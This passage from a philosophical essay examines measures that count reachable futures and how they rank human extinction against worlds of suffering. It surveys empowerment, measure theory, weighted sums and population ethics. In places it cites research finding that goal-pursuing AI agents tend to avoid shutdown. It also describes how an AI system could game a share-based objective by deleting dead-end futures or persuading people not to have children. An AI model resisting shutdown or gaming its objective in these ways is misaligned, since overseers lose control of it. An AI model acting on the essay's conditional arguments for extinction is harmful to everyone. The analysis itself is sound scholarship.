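- Emptiness: no live future can follow extinction, so its reachable set has size zero.
- Negligible share: extinct states are a vanishingly small part of all the states in which the world could end up.
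- Zero probability: extinction has no chance of happening.

The three claims are easy to confuse because in probability theory a set of measure zero has probability zero. But no two of them imply the third, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Live futures after extinction | Extinct share of possible states | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life would arise again after any extinction, but extinction never happens | Some | One in a million | Zero |
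| Life would never return, and the only live state never leads to the only extinct one | None | Half | Zero |
| Life would never return, and a coin toss decides whether everyone dies | None | One in a million | Half |

The first two rows concern what would follow an extinction that never happens. The question still makes sense, because a hypothetical question can have an answer even if its condition is never met.

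### Nothing live to reach

Extinction gets measure zero if the set of futures counted from it is empty. The set is empty if extinction is an absorbing state and only live futures count.

1. Every state that can follow extinction is also extinct.
2. So no course of events that starts from extinction contains sentient life, and the set of live futures reachable from it is empty.
3. Every measure gives the empty set a size of zero.

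The last step holds because the combined size of separate sets is the sum of their sizes. Combining the garden's 16 futures with the empty set gives the same 16 futures, so the empty set must have size zero.

Extinction's measure of zero does not depend on how finely we divide live futures. Suppose we split the single future of the settled good world according to which of 32 songs a bird sings on the first morning. That world then has 32 futures, more than the garden has, unless we split the garden's futures in the same way. Extinction's measure stays at zero because it has no futures to split.

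The assumption that extinction is absorbing matters more. Suppose life had a one in a thousand chance of arising again on a dead planet, and would then have 5,000 possible futures. A plain count doesn't weight futures by probability, so extinction would score 5,000 and rank above even the open hell, which has 64. The expected number of live futures would be 5, which is still more than the settled good world has.

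Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, derive a similar zero for a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward. They describe death in two ways. In one, the environment can stop producing observations, so the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability of death. In the other, the agent enters a state it can never leave, where it receives the same observation and zero reward forever. They prove that any given plan of action has the same value under both descriptions. Certain death is worth zero under either, however likely death was beforehand, because the future rewards are either absent or all zero.

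### The logarithm of nothing

Empowerment also gives extinction a score of zero, but for a different reason. It is the logarithm of an effective number of outcomes, extinction leaves only one outcome, and the logarithm of one is zero. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example with three states, one of them absorbing. An agent in the absorbing state has exactly one successor state however far ahead it looks. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that a dead agent has no empowerment, because every action from a terminal state leads back to that state.

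Extinction gets measure zero if we count the extinct state as one state, because the logarithm of one is zero. If we count only live states, none are left, and the measure is the logarithm of zero. By convention this is minus infinity, because the logarithm falls without limit as a number approaches zero.

The table applies both conventions to the four worlds, using base-2 logarithms. The last column counts extinction as one more future for each world, on the assumption that it could follow from any of them.

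| World | Live futures | Logarithm of live futures | Logarithm with extinction counted as a future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hell | 64 | 6 | 6.02 |
| Garden | 16 | 4 | 4.09 |
| Settled good world | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

If extinction scores minus infinity, any option with some chance of extinction has an expected score of minus infinity, whether that chance is tiny or 99%. Real options all carry some risk of extinction, so they all have the same expected score.

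The other convention avoids this, but it gives the settled good world a score of 1 only because its people might die out. If they made themselves perfectly safe, only one future would remain, and their world's score would fall to zero, the same as extinction.

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 rule that every state must satisfy at least one possible goal also keeps their measure of human power from reaching minus infinity. A similar rule about courses of events did the same in their 2025 paper. If the extinct state satisfies exactly one of a person's possible goals, that person has log₂ 1, or zero, bits of power. But an empty world satisfies many goals that people have, such as an end to war or clean rivers. If it satisfied eight of them, the 2026 formula would give a dead person 3 bits of power. The 2025 paper suggests letting each course of events satisfy exactly one goal, which would prevent this.

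Combined power after extinction also depends on whether we count the dead. Eight billion dead people with zero bits each would have a combined power of about −33 bits. If we left them out, the sum inside the formula's logarithm would have no terms, and combined power would be plus infinity. Heitzig and Potham expect population ethics to cause difficulties when people apply the formula on a very large scale.

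### A tree with a dead end at every fork

To see when extinct states are a negligible share, imagine a tree in which every live state has *k* live successors and one extinct successor. Extinction is absorbing, and all the extinct branches lead to the same state. After *n* steps there are *k*ⁿ live states and one extinct state, so the extinct share is

1/(*k*ⁿ + 1).

With *k* = 2, this is one in 1,025 after ten steps. The share approaches zero as the tree grows.

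The result is different if we count histories, meaning whole paths through the tree. One history ends in extinction at the first step, *k* end at the second, *k*² at the third, and so on. After *n* steps the number of extinct histories is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹ = (*k*ⁿ − 1)/(*k* − 1).

There are also *k*ⁿ live histories. The extinct share of all histories is therefore (*k*ⁿ − 1)/(*k*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), which approaches 1/*k*. With *k* = 2, about half of all histories end in extinction.

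To turn either share into a probability, we need to know how likely each branch is. If all *k* + 1 successors of a live state are equally likely, the chance of surviving *n* steps is (*k*/(*k* + 1))ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The table gives the results for *k* = 2.

| Steps | Live states | Extinct share of states | Extinct share of histories | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
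| 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 43% | 56% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 49% | 87% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 50% | 98% |

The last two columns differ because there are few short histories, but they are likely. After ten steps, the history that ended at the first step is only one of 2,047, but it has a probability of one third.

The share of states does matter in one line of research on artificial agents. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies how agents that pursue their goals perfectly behave on average across many possible goals. Such agents tend not to stay in any particular state when there are many others in which they could stay, though they may pass through it. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, so if it tends not to stay in one, it must tend not to enter it. Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and the paper concludes that in many such situations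 most goals favour avoiding it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the argument with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right that leads to further states, or shut down permanently, where only a very particular goal makes shutdown the best choice.

Suppose a goal assigns each end state in the tree an independent random value. After ten steps, extinction would be the best outcome for only one goal in 1,025. But this figure depends on treating extinction as a single state. If the last civilisation could leave any of 1,024 sets of ruins, and each counted as a separate state, extinction would be best for half of all goals. The argument also concerns what agents would choose, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance of an accident.

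Empowerment can also hide the number of dead ends. In one state of Jung and colleagues' three-state example, an agent has two actions with different outcomes. Over five steps it has 32 sequences of actions, many of which lead into the absorbing state. If the agent picks a sequence at random, the effective number of outcomes is 1.14. Empowerment uses the most favourable weighting of the sequences, which keeps the number at 2. So a state can keep its empowerment even as random action becomes more likely to be fatal.

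### A hazard of 1% per century

Suppose all sentient life has a 1% chance of ending in each century. The probability of surviving *n* centuries is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 centuries and 0.7% for 500. The number of live futures does not affect this probability. If that number doubled every century, there would be about 10³⁰ live futures after 100 centuries, but the probability that any of them came about would still be about 37%.

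*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses a hazard of this kind in an economic model of human extinction. With a constant hazard *M* in each period, the probability that extinction comes at time *T* is

(1 − *M*)ᵀ*M*.

These probabilities add up to one, so extinction is certain eventually. In the model, the population grows by a fixed proportion *g* each period until then. Expected total welfare is finite as long as (1 − *M*)(1 + *g*) is less than one. With a hazard of 1%, the expected total is finite if growth is 0.5% but infinite if growth is 2%, even though extinction is certain in both cases.

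A hazard that falls quickly enough leaves some chance of surviving forever. If it started at 1% per century and halved every century, that chance would be about 98%, so extinction would have a probability of about 2%, not zero.

Suppose a defence against asteroids and pandemics would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5% per century. The chance of surviving 100 centuries would rise from 37% to 61%. A planner who took "measure zero" to mean "probability zero" would see no reason to fund the defence, because nothing can lower a probability that is already zero.

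A routine calculation can introduce the same mistake. In Martin and colleagues' first description of death, a 1% chance of dying means that the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to 0.99. Dividing each by 0.99 makes the total one. The new probabilities are correct if the agent survives, but anyone who used them to decide how to survive would be ignoring the risk of death.

Long survival can also make the danger seem to disappear. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. As AIXI survives longer, its estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero, whatever the true chance is. Suppose we begin by considering a hazard of zero and a hazard of 1% per century equally likely. After surviving 500 centuries, we would consider a hazard of zero about 150 times as likely. If the true hazard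 were 1%, the few civilisations that lasted that long would all wrongly conclude that it was probably zero.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is as natural to interpret missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next as it is to interpret it as death. A hypothesis that predicts events for 500 centuries and no further might describe a world that ends, or it might just be incomplete.

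### What counts as a different future

The set of futures after extinction is empty only if we exclude lifeless ones. A dead planet still has many possible futures. A microstate is a complete specification of every particle in a system. The measured entropy of a gram of quartz at room temperature implies that it has about 10 to the power of 2 × 10²² microstates, a number with some 20 billion trillion digits. If the laws of physics are deterministic, each microstate leads to exactly one future. If we know only a planet's size, composition and temperature, it then has as many possible futures as microstates.

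Counting microstates could even favour extinction. Entropy rises with the number of microstates, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. Christov-Moore and colleagues use this law to explain why living agents must keep using energy to avoid terminal states. If everything on an isolated planet died and decayed, the planet would have at least as many microstates as before, so extinction would score at least as high as the living world it replaced.

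In Usk's theory of open branches, the bottom of the scale is a supermassive black hole, which has no options left. But a lifeless planet could keep reaching new physical states for a very long time, so by one of Usk's definitions it would not have collapsed.

To get back to zero, we have to treat many microstates as the same. Empowerment does this by counting only states of the agent's sensors, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes. Two arrangements of atoms that no sensor can distinguish therefore count as one. If nothing is left to sense them, all the arrangements of a dead planet count as one, and its score is zero. But a sensor does not have to belong to a sentient being, so a robot without feelings that outlived all sentient life could still have many options and a high score.

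Someone also has to decide how precise the sensors are. With unlimited precision, almost any two actions have different results, so every state gets the maximum score. When Jung and colleagues simulated systems whose positions and speeds vary continuously, they added a little random noise so that very small differences would not count. Choosing the precision is a technical matter in a simulation, but in a moral theory it means judging which differences between futures matter. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen level of detail or set of goals could lead an AI system into "wishful thinking" about human power.

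Another decision is whether to count only what somebody chooses. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, study an agent that seeks variety in its future actions and states. A parameter β sets the weight of the world's randomness relative to the agent's choices. They simulate the agent on a grid with two sources of food and set β to zero, so that only choices count. An agent that runs out of energy can only stay where it is, while the food goes on appearing and disappearing. Counting those changes would add variety to the score even after the agent's death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote rule this out by assigning every state without energy a value of zero, on the grounds that the agent can generate no more variety.

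*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which randomness and choice count equally. An agent can either read an unknown piece of information or trigger a random event that teaches it nothing. Either way, it then enters an absorbing state, which adds nothing more to the score. But the random event adds log 2, so the best policy is to choose it two times out of three. Under the same rule, the last moment before certain extinction would score zero if there were only one way to die, but would get a positive score if a coin toss decided between two.

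A measure that counts choices gives extinction zero, but it also gives zero to any world whose inhabitants have no choices. Caged animals that could not affect anything in their lives would score zero however much they felt. A measure that counts experiences would include their futures, but we would then have to decide how different two experiences must be to count as two. We can use physics to work out which states are possible, but not to decide which of these differences are worth counting.

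### Infinite sets of histories

Suppose we agree on which futures are different and there are infinitely many of them. We still need a measure, and the natural choice would be a uniform one, which favours no part of the space over any other.

A uniform measure exists for endless sequences of coin tosses. The sequences that begin with heads together have measure one half, those that begin with two heads have measure one quarter, and so on. Any single sequence has measure zero.

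But a history may also involve quantities that can take any value on a continuous scale, such as the position of an object at every moment. Describing such a history may take infinitely many independent numbers, in which case the space of histories has infinitely many dimensions. A uniform measure would give a region the same size wherever we moved it, but no useful measure can do this in infinitely many dimensions.

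1. Take a ball of radius 1, which contains all the histories within a distance of 1 from some chosen history.
2. From its centre, move half a unit in each of infinitely many perpendicular directions, and draw a ball of radius ¼ around each point you reach. The centres of these small balls are about 0.71 apart, so the balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside the large one.
3. The small balls are shifted copies of one another, so they must all have the same size. If that size is above zero, the large ball has infinite size.
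4. If the size is zero, the whole space has size zero. In the spaces that mathematicians normally use for histories, we can cover everything with a sequence of such balls, and a sum of zeros is zero.

In two or three dimensions only finitely many small balls fit inside the large one, so the problem does not arise. In infinitely many dimensions, getting sizes that are neither zero nor infinite requires giving some regions more weight than others. Wissner-Gross and Freer weight paths by their probability. Other weights are possible, and they might change the ranking of worlds.

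A measure can also give positive weight to a single point, which mathematicians call a point mass. For example, any exact amount of rain above zero tomorrow has probability zero, just as a point on a line has zero length. But the probability of no rain may be 60%, even though zero is also a single amount.

Extinction can have a point mass in the same way. Martin and colleagues effectively give it one when they add death to the list of possible observations and assign it all the missing probability. If the chance of death is 1%, the live histories together have the other 99%, and each of them may have measure zero. The extinct outcome then has more weight than any individual live history, though far less than all of them together.

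If the weights are probabilities, this accurately describes the risk. But if we also used them as the sizes of reachable sets, we would count extinction as a future worth keeping open and give it a score of 0.01 instead of zero, because the extinct outcome can still be reached from itself.

### When only humans die out

The zero also depends on whose futures we count. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that a terminal state is terminal for a particular agent. A person who has died can no longer affect anything, but other people still can. Likewise, if humans died out and crows survived, human empowerment would be zero but crow empowerment would not.

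Suppose the garden has 16 live futures, and an epidemic that kills only humans would leave six, all with other sentient animals in them. A measure of all sentient futures would fall from 16 to six, while a measure of human futures would fall to zero. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power covers only humans, so the surviving animals would not affect it.

A measure restricted to humans also requires us to decide who is human, which Heitzig and Potham list among the questions likely to arise in very large applications. Mogensen imagines a future of scanned minds running on computers. The set of human futures there may be enormous if those minds count as human, but it is empty if they don't, even if they can feel and choose as much as we do.

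## Whether the measure escapes the case for extinction

Extinction scores zero on a futures measure because no live future can follow it. Zero is the worst possible score as long as every future counts in a world's favour. But all the futures of the open hell are terrible, and it seems odd to count them in its favour. An obvious remedy is to give each live future a *moral weight*, a positive or negative number that says how much the future adds to or takes from the score. The score of a situation *x* is then

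S(x) = Σ w(f),

where the sum runs over the live futures *f* that are reachable from *x*, and w(f) is the moral weight of each one. Suppose that there are finitely many of them, so that the sum always exists. If some weights are negative, S is no longer a measure in the strict sense, because it can give a set a size below zero. Mathematicians call it a signed measure.

Extinction still scores zero whatever the weights are, because a sum with no terms is zero. Whether extinction is best therefore depends on the scores of the other available worlds.

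- If no future has a negative weight, no world scores below zero. Extinction is never strictly best, though it ties with any world whose futures all have a weight of zero.
- If each future's weight is its suffering with a minus sign, no world scores above zero. Extinction is never strictly worse than anything, just as in strict negative utilitarianism.
- If some weights are positive and others negative, extinction is strictly best when every other available world scores below zero, and only then.

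Counting reachable futures does not determine which weights to use. Depending on the weights they choose, someone who starts from this idea could end up never favouring extinction or never objecting to it.

If futures are weighted by suffering, the sum ranks extinction the same way as strict negative utilitarianism but can rank other worlds differently. Suppose one world has 64 possible futures, each with suffering of 1, and another has a single future with suffering of 50. The sum is −64 for the first and −50 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Under strict negative utilitarianism, the first is better because only one of its 64 futures will happen.

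### Four weights for the four worlds

The table scores the four worlds under four weights. As before, the garden has 16 live futures with suffering 2 and happiness 10, the settled good world has one live future with suffering 1 and happiness 20, and the open hell has 64 with suffering 100 and no happiness.

| World | Every future counts as 1 | Minus suffering | Happiness minus suffering | Happiness minus suffering, with negatives cut to zero |
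|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 16 | −32 | 128 | 128 |
| Settled good world | 1 | −1 | 19 | 19 |
| Open hell | 64 | −6,400 | −6,400 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the weight is happiness minus suffering, extinction ranks third. It is the right choice if the only alternative is the open hell, but the wrong one if the garden or the settled good world is available. The total view gives the same verdicts on extinction, but it ranks the settled good world above the garden because it does not multiply the value of a future by the number of futures.

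Cutting the negative weights to zero stops bad futures from counting in a world's favour and ensures that extinction is never strictly best. But the open hell then ties with extinction, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either. It also gives no reason to reduce the suffering in each of the hell's futures from 100 to 1, since the score would stay at zero. And if a mistake made all 64 of those futures reachable from the garden, the garden would still score 128.

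The weak form of negative utilitarianism also gives mixed weights, since it counts a future's happiness minus *c* times its suffering. The garden ranks below extinction once *c* is above 5, but the settled good world ranks above extinction until *c* passes 20, when extinction becomes the highest ranked of the four worlds. So a theory with mixed weights can be close to negative utilitarianism in practice, depending on how heavily it counts suffering and which options people have.

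### Sums, probabilities and rewards

The weighted sum contains no probabilities, so it is not an expected value. According to Mogensen, the simplest way to evaluate the gamble of human survival is to give each possible outcome a probability and a value, then compare the expected value if humanity survives with the expected value if it does not. The two methods can give different answers about whether extinction would be better.

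Suppose a world has one good future with a weight of 10 and three bad ones with weights of −5 each. The sum is −5, which is worse than extinction. But if the good future has a probability of 97% and each bad one 1%, the expected value is 9.55. Judging by the sum would mean preferring extinction to a world that is almost certain to go well, because there are more ways for it to go badly.

Like a plain count, the sum depends on how finely we divide the futures. A world with one future of weight 10 and another of weight −6 scores 4. If we split the bad future into two, each with weight −6, the score becomes −2 and extinction is better. With probabilities this problem disappears, because each half has half the probability and the expected value stays the same.

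Anyone using moral weights should therefore multiply each one by its future's probability. This changes many scores, but extinction stays at zero, and the result still depends on whether the weights are positive or negative. Martin and colleagues prove two similar results about an artificial agent that knows how its environment works, maximises its expected future reward and values death at zero. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain immediate death whenever it can.

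Martin and colleagues find this surprising because adding the same number to every reward does not normally affect how such agents behave. Suppose an agent can choose between two ways of living, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 in each period. Subtracting 1 from both makes them −0.1 and −0.8, and the first is still better. But the reward for death stays at zero, so death moves from last place to first. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an AI system destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but acknowledge that a suicidal system would be dangerous in other ways.

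An example from Wyeth and Hutter can be adapted to show how negative rewards affect the choice of means. An agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which gives it a reward of 1, and a perilous one, which has a 50% chance of killing it and otherwise gives it 2. The first reward counts for half its size, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers safety. If the rewards are −1 and −2 instead, the values are −1 and −2/3. The agent then prefers the perilous action, even though it hurts twice as much if the agent survives, because it is likely to end the pain sooner.

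### Minimising the number of bad futures

Someone who doubts that good futures can make up for bad ones might adopt a simpler, cautious-sounding aim, such as leaving open as few terrible futures as possible. If one of the garden's 16 futures is terrible, the garden scores 1, which is worse than extinction's score of zero. A world with 1,000 futures, only one of them terrible, also scores 1 and so also ranks below extinction. If every option other than extinction includes at least one terrible future, only extinction can reduce the number to zero.

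The world destruction argument relies on a similar premise, that every available world with sentient life contains some suffering. The premise here is that terrible suffering is possible in every such world, whether or not it occurs. When much about a world is undecided, at least one terrible future is usually still possible, so trying to rule out all such futures works against the openness that a futures measure is supposed to protect.

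Minimising the *probability* of a terrible future has the same implication. That probability is zero after extinction and higher in any live world with even a slight risk. People who want to minimise the risk of catastrophe usually avoid this conclusion by counting extinction as a catastrophe. Extinction then makes catastrophe certain, while the altered garden has a one in 16 chance of it if its futures are equally likely.

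This correction works less well if the measure counts terrible futures instead of using their probability. If extinction counts as one terrible future, it ties with a garden that has one terrible future and beats a garden that has two, even if the other 14 are excellent. If the measure uses probability, the garden wins easily in both cases, but the open hell still ties with extinction because both are certain to be catastrophic.

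### Shares and deletion

Another way to avoid penalising a world for a single bad future is to maximise the share of its live futures that are good. But extinction has no live futures, so its share is 0/0, which is undefined. We could stipulate a value, though none follows from the idea of a share. If we choose 0, extinction ties with the open hell, and if we choose 1, on the grounds that none of its live futures is bad, it ties with the best worlds.

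Even if we exclude extinction, a share has a serious problem, which appears in the first equation of Usk's *Ethophysics*:

p(best) = controllable futures / (controllable futures + uncontrollable futures).

In this theory, a future is controllable if more than half of the states that can immediately follow it keep producing new possibilities. Suppose a world has six controllable futures and four uncontrollable ones, so the controllable share is 0.6. If the four uncontrollable futures become unreachable, the share rises to 1, although no new future has become reachable. If five of the controllable futures also become unreachable, only one future remains and the share is still 1.

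The table compares the share with other objectives. Controllable futures count as good and uncontrollable ones as bad. Lower scores are better in the column for bad futures.

| Futures left | All futures | Good minus bad | Good futures | Bad futures | Share of good futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 good, 4 bad | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 6 good | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
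| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

A vaccine makes some terrible futures unreachable, which is a good reason to develop it. But killing everyone who might catch the disease would also prevent an epidemic. If this removes more good futures than bad ones, the number of good futures minus the number of bad ones falls, but the share of reachable futures that are good does not, as long as at least one good future remains reachable and no bad one does.

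Averages have a similar defect, even for a value that can never be negative. Mogensen discusses perfectionism, the view that excellence in pursuits such as art and science is valuable in itself. In Thomas Hurka's version, excellence cannot be negative, so further achievements can lower the average but not the total. If one generation achieves an excellence of 9 and the next only 3, the total rises from 9 to 12 while the average falls from 9 to 6.

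Hurka finds averaging more plausible than adding for excellence. Mogensen illustrates the idea with Francis Ford Coppola, whose film career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. If we judge humanity's whole history in the same way, an early end could be better than a comfortable decline. Weights that are never negative therefore block the case for extinction only if we add them rather than average them.

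Usk already rejects the overall share as an objective, because an AI system could sacrifice options in some places to improve the share elsewhere. It proposes scoring each state instead, but this score is also a fraction, the proportion of successors that have not collapsed. Usk claims that an AI system could not game this score, since closing off options it considered unimportant would lower its own score.

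That is true if the closed option stays on the list of successors as a dead end. With six open successors out of ten, closing one reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.5. But if one of the four existing dead ends becomes unreachable, the score rises to 6/9, or about 0.67. Removing dead ends also raises the score when Usk's formula extends further ahead, and removing all of them raises the long-run score to 1.

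Usk's safeguards would rule out some of the worst ways of doing this. The ban on force would prevent an AI system from deleting a future by killing the people in it. The system must also be able to reverse any collapse, so if it ended all sentient life, it would have to be able to bring everyone back, and the reachable set would not be empty.

The ban on force does not obviously cover people who don't exist yet. Usk gives existing agents precedence over hypothetical ones. If an AI system persuaded everyone in a troubled region to have no children, it might remove many uncontrollable futures without forcing anybody, and the share would rise.

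### A cap on bad futures

A cap limits bad futures while letting us pursue another goal. For example, we could aim for as many live futures as possible while keeping the probability of a terrible one at or below some maximum. Extinction meets any such cap because it reduces the probability of a terrible live future to zero.

Lowering the cap on the probability of a terrible future by one percentage point can make extinction the only permitted option. Suppose a society can choose extinction or one of three policies, which have a 2%, 5% and 30% chance of a terrible future. If the cap is 2%, only extinction and the first policy are permitted, and the society should choose the policy because extinction has no live futures. If the cap is 1%, only extinction is permitted, even though the first policy has a 98% chance of avoiding a terrible future.

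A fallback rule could prevent this. For example, if no live option meets the cap, the rule could select the live option that comes closest to meeting it. This rule would sensibly select the policy with a 2% risk, but it would also select an option that is certain to be terrible if that were the only live one. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether any world is worse than extinction.

### The price of a full escape

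A theory completely escapes the case for extinction if it never makes extinction the right choice, whatever the alternatives.

1. A possible world that contains nothing but agony is worse than extinction.
2. If there are only two options and one is better, it is right to choose the better one.
3. Suppose that the only options are the world of agony and extinction.

From these it follows that extinction is the right choice. A theory that never implies this must reject one of the first two premises.

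Rejecting the second premise would separate what is right from what is best. A prohibition on killing, for example, might forbid us to end the world of agony even if extinction would be better. But suppose an asteroid is about to end all sentient life painlessly, and the only way to stop it would lead to the world of agony. Letting the asteroid strike would not involve killing anyone. To avoid the conclusion in this case, a theory would need a further duty to keep sentient life going no matter what, and it would still imply that extinction was the better outcome.

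If we keep the second premise, we can fully escape the case for extinction only by denying that any possible world is worse than extinction. For a weighted sum, this means that no future may have a negative weight. If one did, a world in which it was the only reachable future would score below zero, and extinction would be better. Giving the worst futures a weight of zero keeps extinction from being strictly better, but a world in which only those futures were reachable would tie with extinction. For survival to be better in every case, even a future of pure agony must have a positive weight, as it does in a plain count.

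Giving extinction a negative score does not avoid the problem. Wyeth and Hutter let the evaluator assign any utility to a history that ends, so we could add a penalty of 1,000 for extinction. The open hell, at −6,400, would still be worse. If there is no limit to how bad a world can be, then for any finite penalty, some possible world is worse than extinction. An infinite penalty would make every option with a risk of extinction equally bad, as the logarithm of zero does.

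The best support for the first premise is the principle, which Mogensen calls extremely plausible, that adding a life not worth living always makes an outcome worse. Adding one life of agony to a world where nobody exists therefore makes it worse, and adding each further such life makes it worse again. By transitivity, a world containing only such lives, however many, is worse than an empty one.

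Average utilitarianism rejects the principle. Parfit imagined a hell whose tyrants truthfully promise their victims that any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. On this view, having children would make things better because it would raise average welfare. Most population ethicists find that extremely implausible, but other people may not. Mogensen and his colleagues found that people tended to approve of adding miserable lives that raised the average when they compared concrete examples, but tended to disapprove when they considered the question in the abstract. Their average rating in the abstract case was 3.31, on a scale where 1 was very bad and 4 was neutral. These responses cast some doubt on the general principle, but they do not show that a world of agony would be better than an empty one, which has no average to raise.

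One reason to deny the first premise is that humanity may be worth preserving for its own sake. G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even if something more valuable could replace them. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in this way because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Mogensen replies that Cohen wanted to conserve only what is valuable on the whole, and so excluded unjust social arrangements even if they had some good features. If humanity's survival would bring so much suffering that the total view favoured extinction, Mogensen thinks this would be strong evidence that humanity was not valuable on the whole. The reply is stronger if survival would bring nothing but agony.

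A perfectionist who thinks that excellence is the only good can deny the premise more directly. If excellence has no negative counterpart, no future can have a negative weight. Hurka leans towards this view but does not fully accept it. Its drawback is that suffering does not count at all. A world of agony without any achievements would be no better or worse than extinction, and adding a single fine poem would make that world better than extinction.

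The claim that extinction and the world of agony are incomparable, which would mean that extinction is not required, conflicts with the principle about adding bad lives. The clearest candidates for incomparability are also cases with something to weigh on both sides, and a world containing only agony has nothing to weigh against its suffering.

A more limited proposal changes how a future's weight is calculated from the lives in it. The *procreation asymmetry* is the view that adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. If we gave good lives a value of zero and added everything up, one life not worth living would make any future worse than extinction. Mogensen argues that the asymmetry does not imply this, because its defenders have good reason to deny that something bad and something neutral always add up to something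 bad. He uses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which the numbers give each person's lifetime welfare.

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B only adds a life worth living to A, so on this view it is not worse than A. C is better than B, since its total is higher and its people are equally well off, so C cannot be worse than A either. But C differs from A only in that the first person is worse off, which is bad, and a second person exists, which is supposed to be neutral. For C not to be worse than A, the supposedly neutral addition must cancel the loss.

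If good lives can cancel losses in this way, a future with many happy people and a few miserable ones need not be worse than extinction. Mogensen adds that good lives may also cancel gains, so the asymmetry makes it harder to show that survival would be better. Extinction is still better in the world of agony, which has no good lives to cancel anything.

Mogensen thinks human extinction would be preferable on any "minimally plausible moral outlook" if a high enough proportion of future lives would be horrible. This claim rests on intuition more than argument, but it is easy to accept because denying it requires either ignoring suffering or saying that something else makes even a world of pure agony worth continuing. Accepting it commits us to much less than strict negative utilitarianism, which implies that a single pinprick is reason enough to end an otherwise happy world.

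The concession is larger when we are uncertain about the future. Suppose that, on the total view, survival will lead either to a future worth 8, like those of the garden, or to one worth −100, like those of the open hell. If the probability of the bad future is *p*, the expected value of survival is 8(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 8 − 108*p*, which is negative if *p* is more than about 7.4%. Someone who accepts both premises and maximises expected value would therefore choose extinction even with a 90% chance that life would go well, unless there was another way to reduce the risk.

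## What a measure of futures approves in place of extinction

A plain count of live futures never ranks extinction above another world, but it may justify other things that are just as hard to accept.

### Dreadful options and excellent ones

*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) discusses an example that Sen uses to object to measuring freedom by counting options. In one scenario, somebody orders you to read Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*, which you would have chosen anyway. In another, somebody orders you to read about a matinee idol, which you would never have chosen. You have one option in each case, so the first axiom of Pattanaik and Xu's theorem implies that you are equally free in both, which Sen finds absurd.

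The objection also applies to larger sets. If counting options is the right way to measure freedom, three dreadful jobs offer as much freedom as three excellent ones, and four dreadful jobs offer more. The open hell, with its 64 terrible futures, outranks the garden for the same reason.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the problem to the axiom that Sen rejects. Foster keeps that axiom but weakens the other two. An extra option then need not increase freedom, and adding the same option to two sets may produce a tie. Only three kinds of ranking remain: the plain count, a count that stops at some cap, and a ranking in which all sets are equal. With a cap of 16, the garden would tie with the open hell, but no cap would put the garden ahead.

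Foster defends counting by saying that ignoring quality is not a fault if we know nothing about the options except their number. That may be roughly our position when we think about the very distant future, but in the open hell we know that every future contains suffering of 100.

If we do know which options people prefer, we can rank a set by its best option, but this assumes that somebody will be able to choose it. Foster points out that if nature picks an option at random, a person might want the set with the highest average, and if a mortal enemy picks, the set whose worst option is least bad. Suppose a world has three reachable futures, worth 10, 2 and −20 on the total view.

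| Who or what decides | Value with all three futures | Value without the worst future |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose the best | 10 | 10 |
| Chance, with equal odds | −2.7 | 6 |
| An enemy | −20 | 2 |

Extinction scores 0, which is worse than this world if people will choose its best future, but better if chance or an enemy will decide. When chance or an enemy decides, losing a future also improves the world's score.

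### Counting only what someone might choose

Other economists keep the count but leave out options that nobody reasonable would choose. In Sen's example, a buyer gains no better opportunities from a second car that is much like the first but has a defective gearbox. Jones and Sugden proposed a rule of this kind in 1982, and Pattanaik and Xu a similar one in 1998. Under Pattanaik and Xu's rule, an extra option adds nothing to freedom if every reasonable person would rank it below something already available.

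This rule doesn't necessarily lower the open hell's score. It compares the options in a set only with one another, and the hell's 64 futures all contain the same amount of suffering. If reasonable people could disagree about which of them is least bad, all 64 still count. To exclude them, we need a standard from outside the set. The philosopher Joseph Raz suggests that options must be good enough in themselves to contribute to the value of autonomy. None of the hell's futures would meet this standard, so the hell would tie with extinction, as it did when we cut negative weights to zero.

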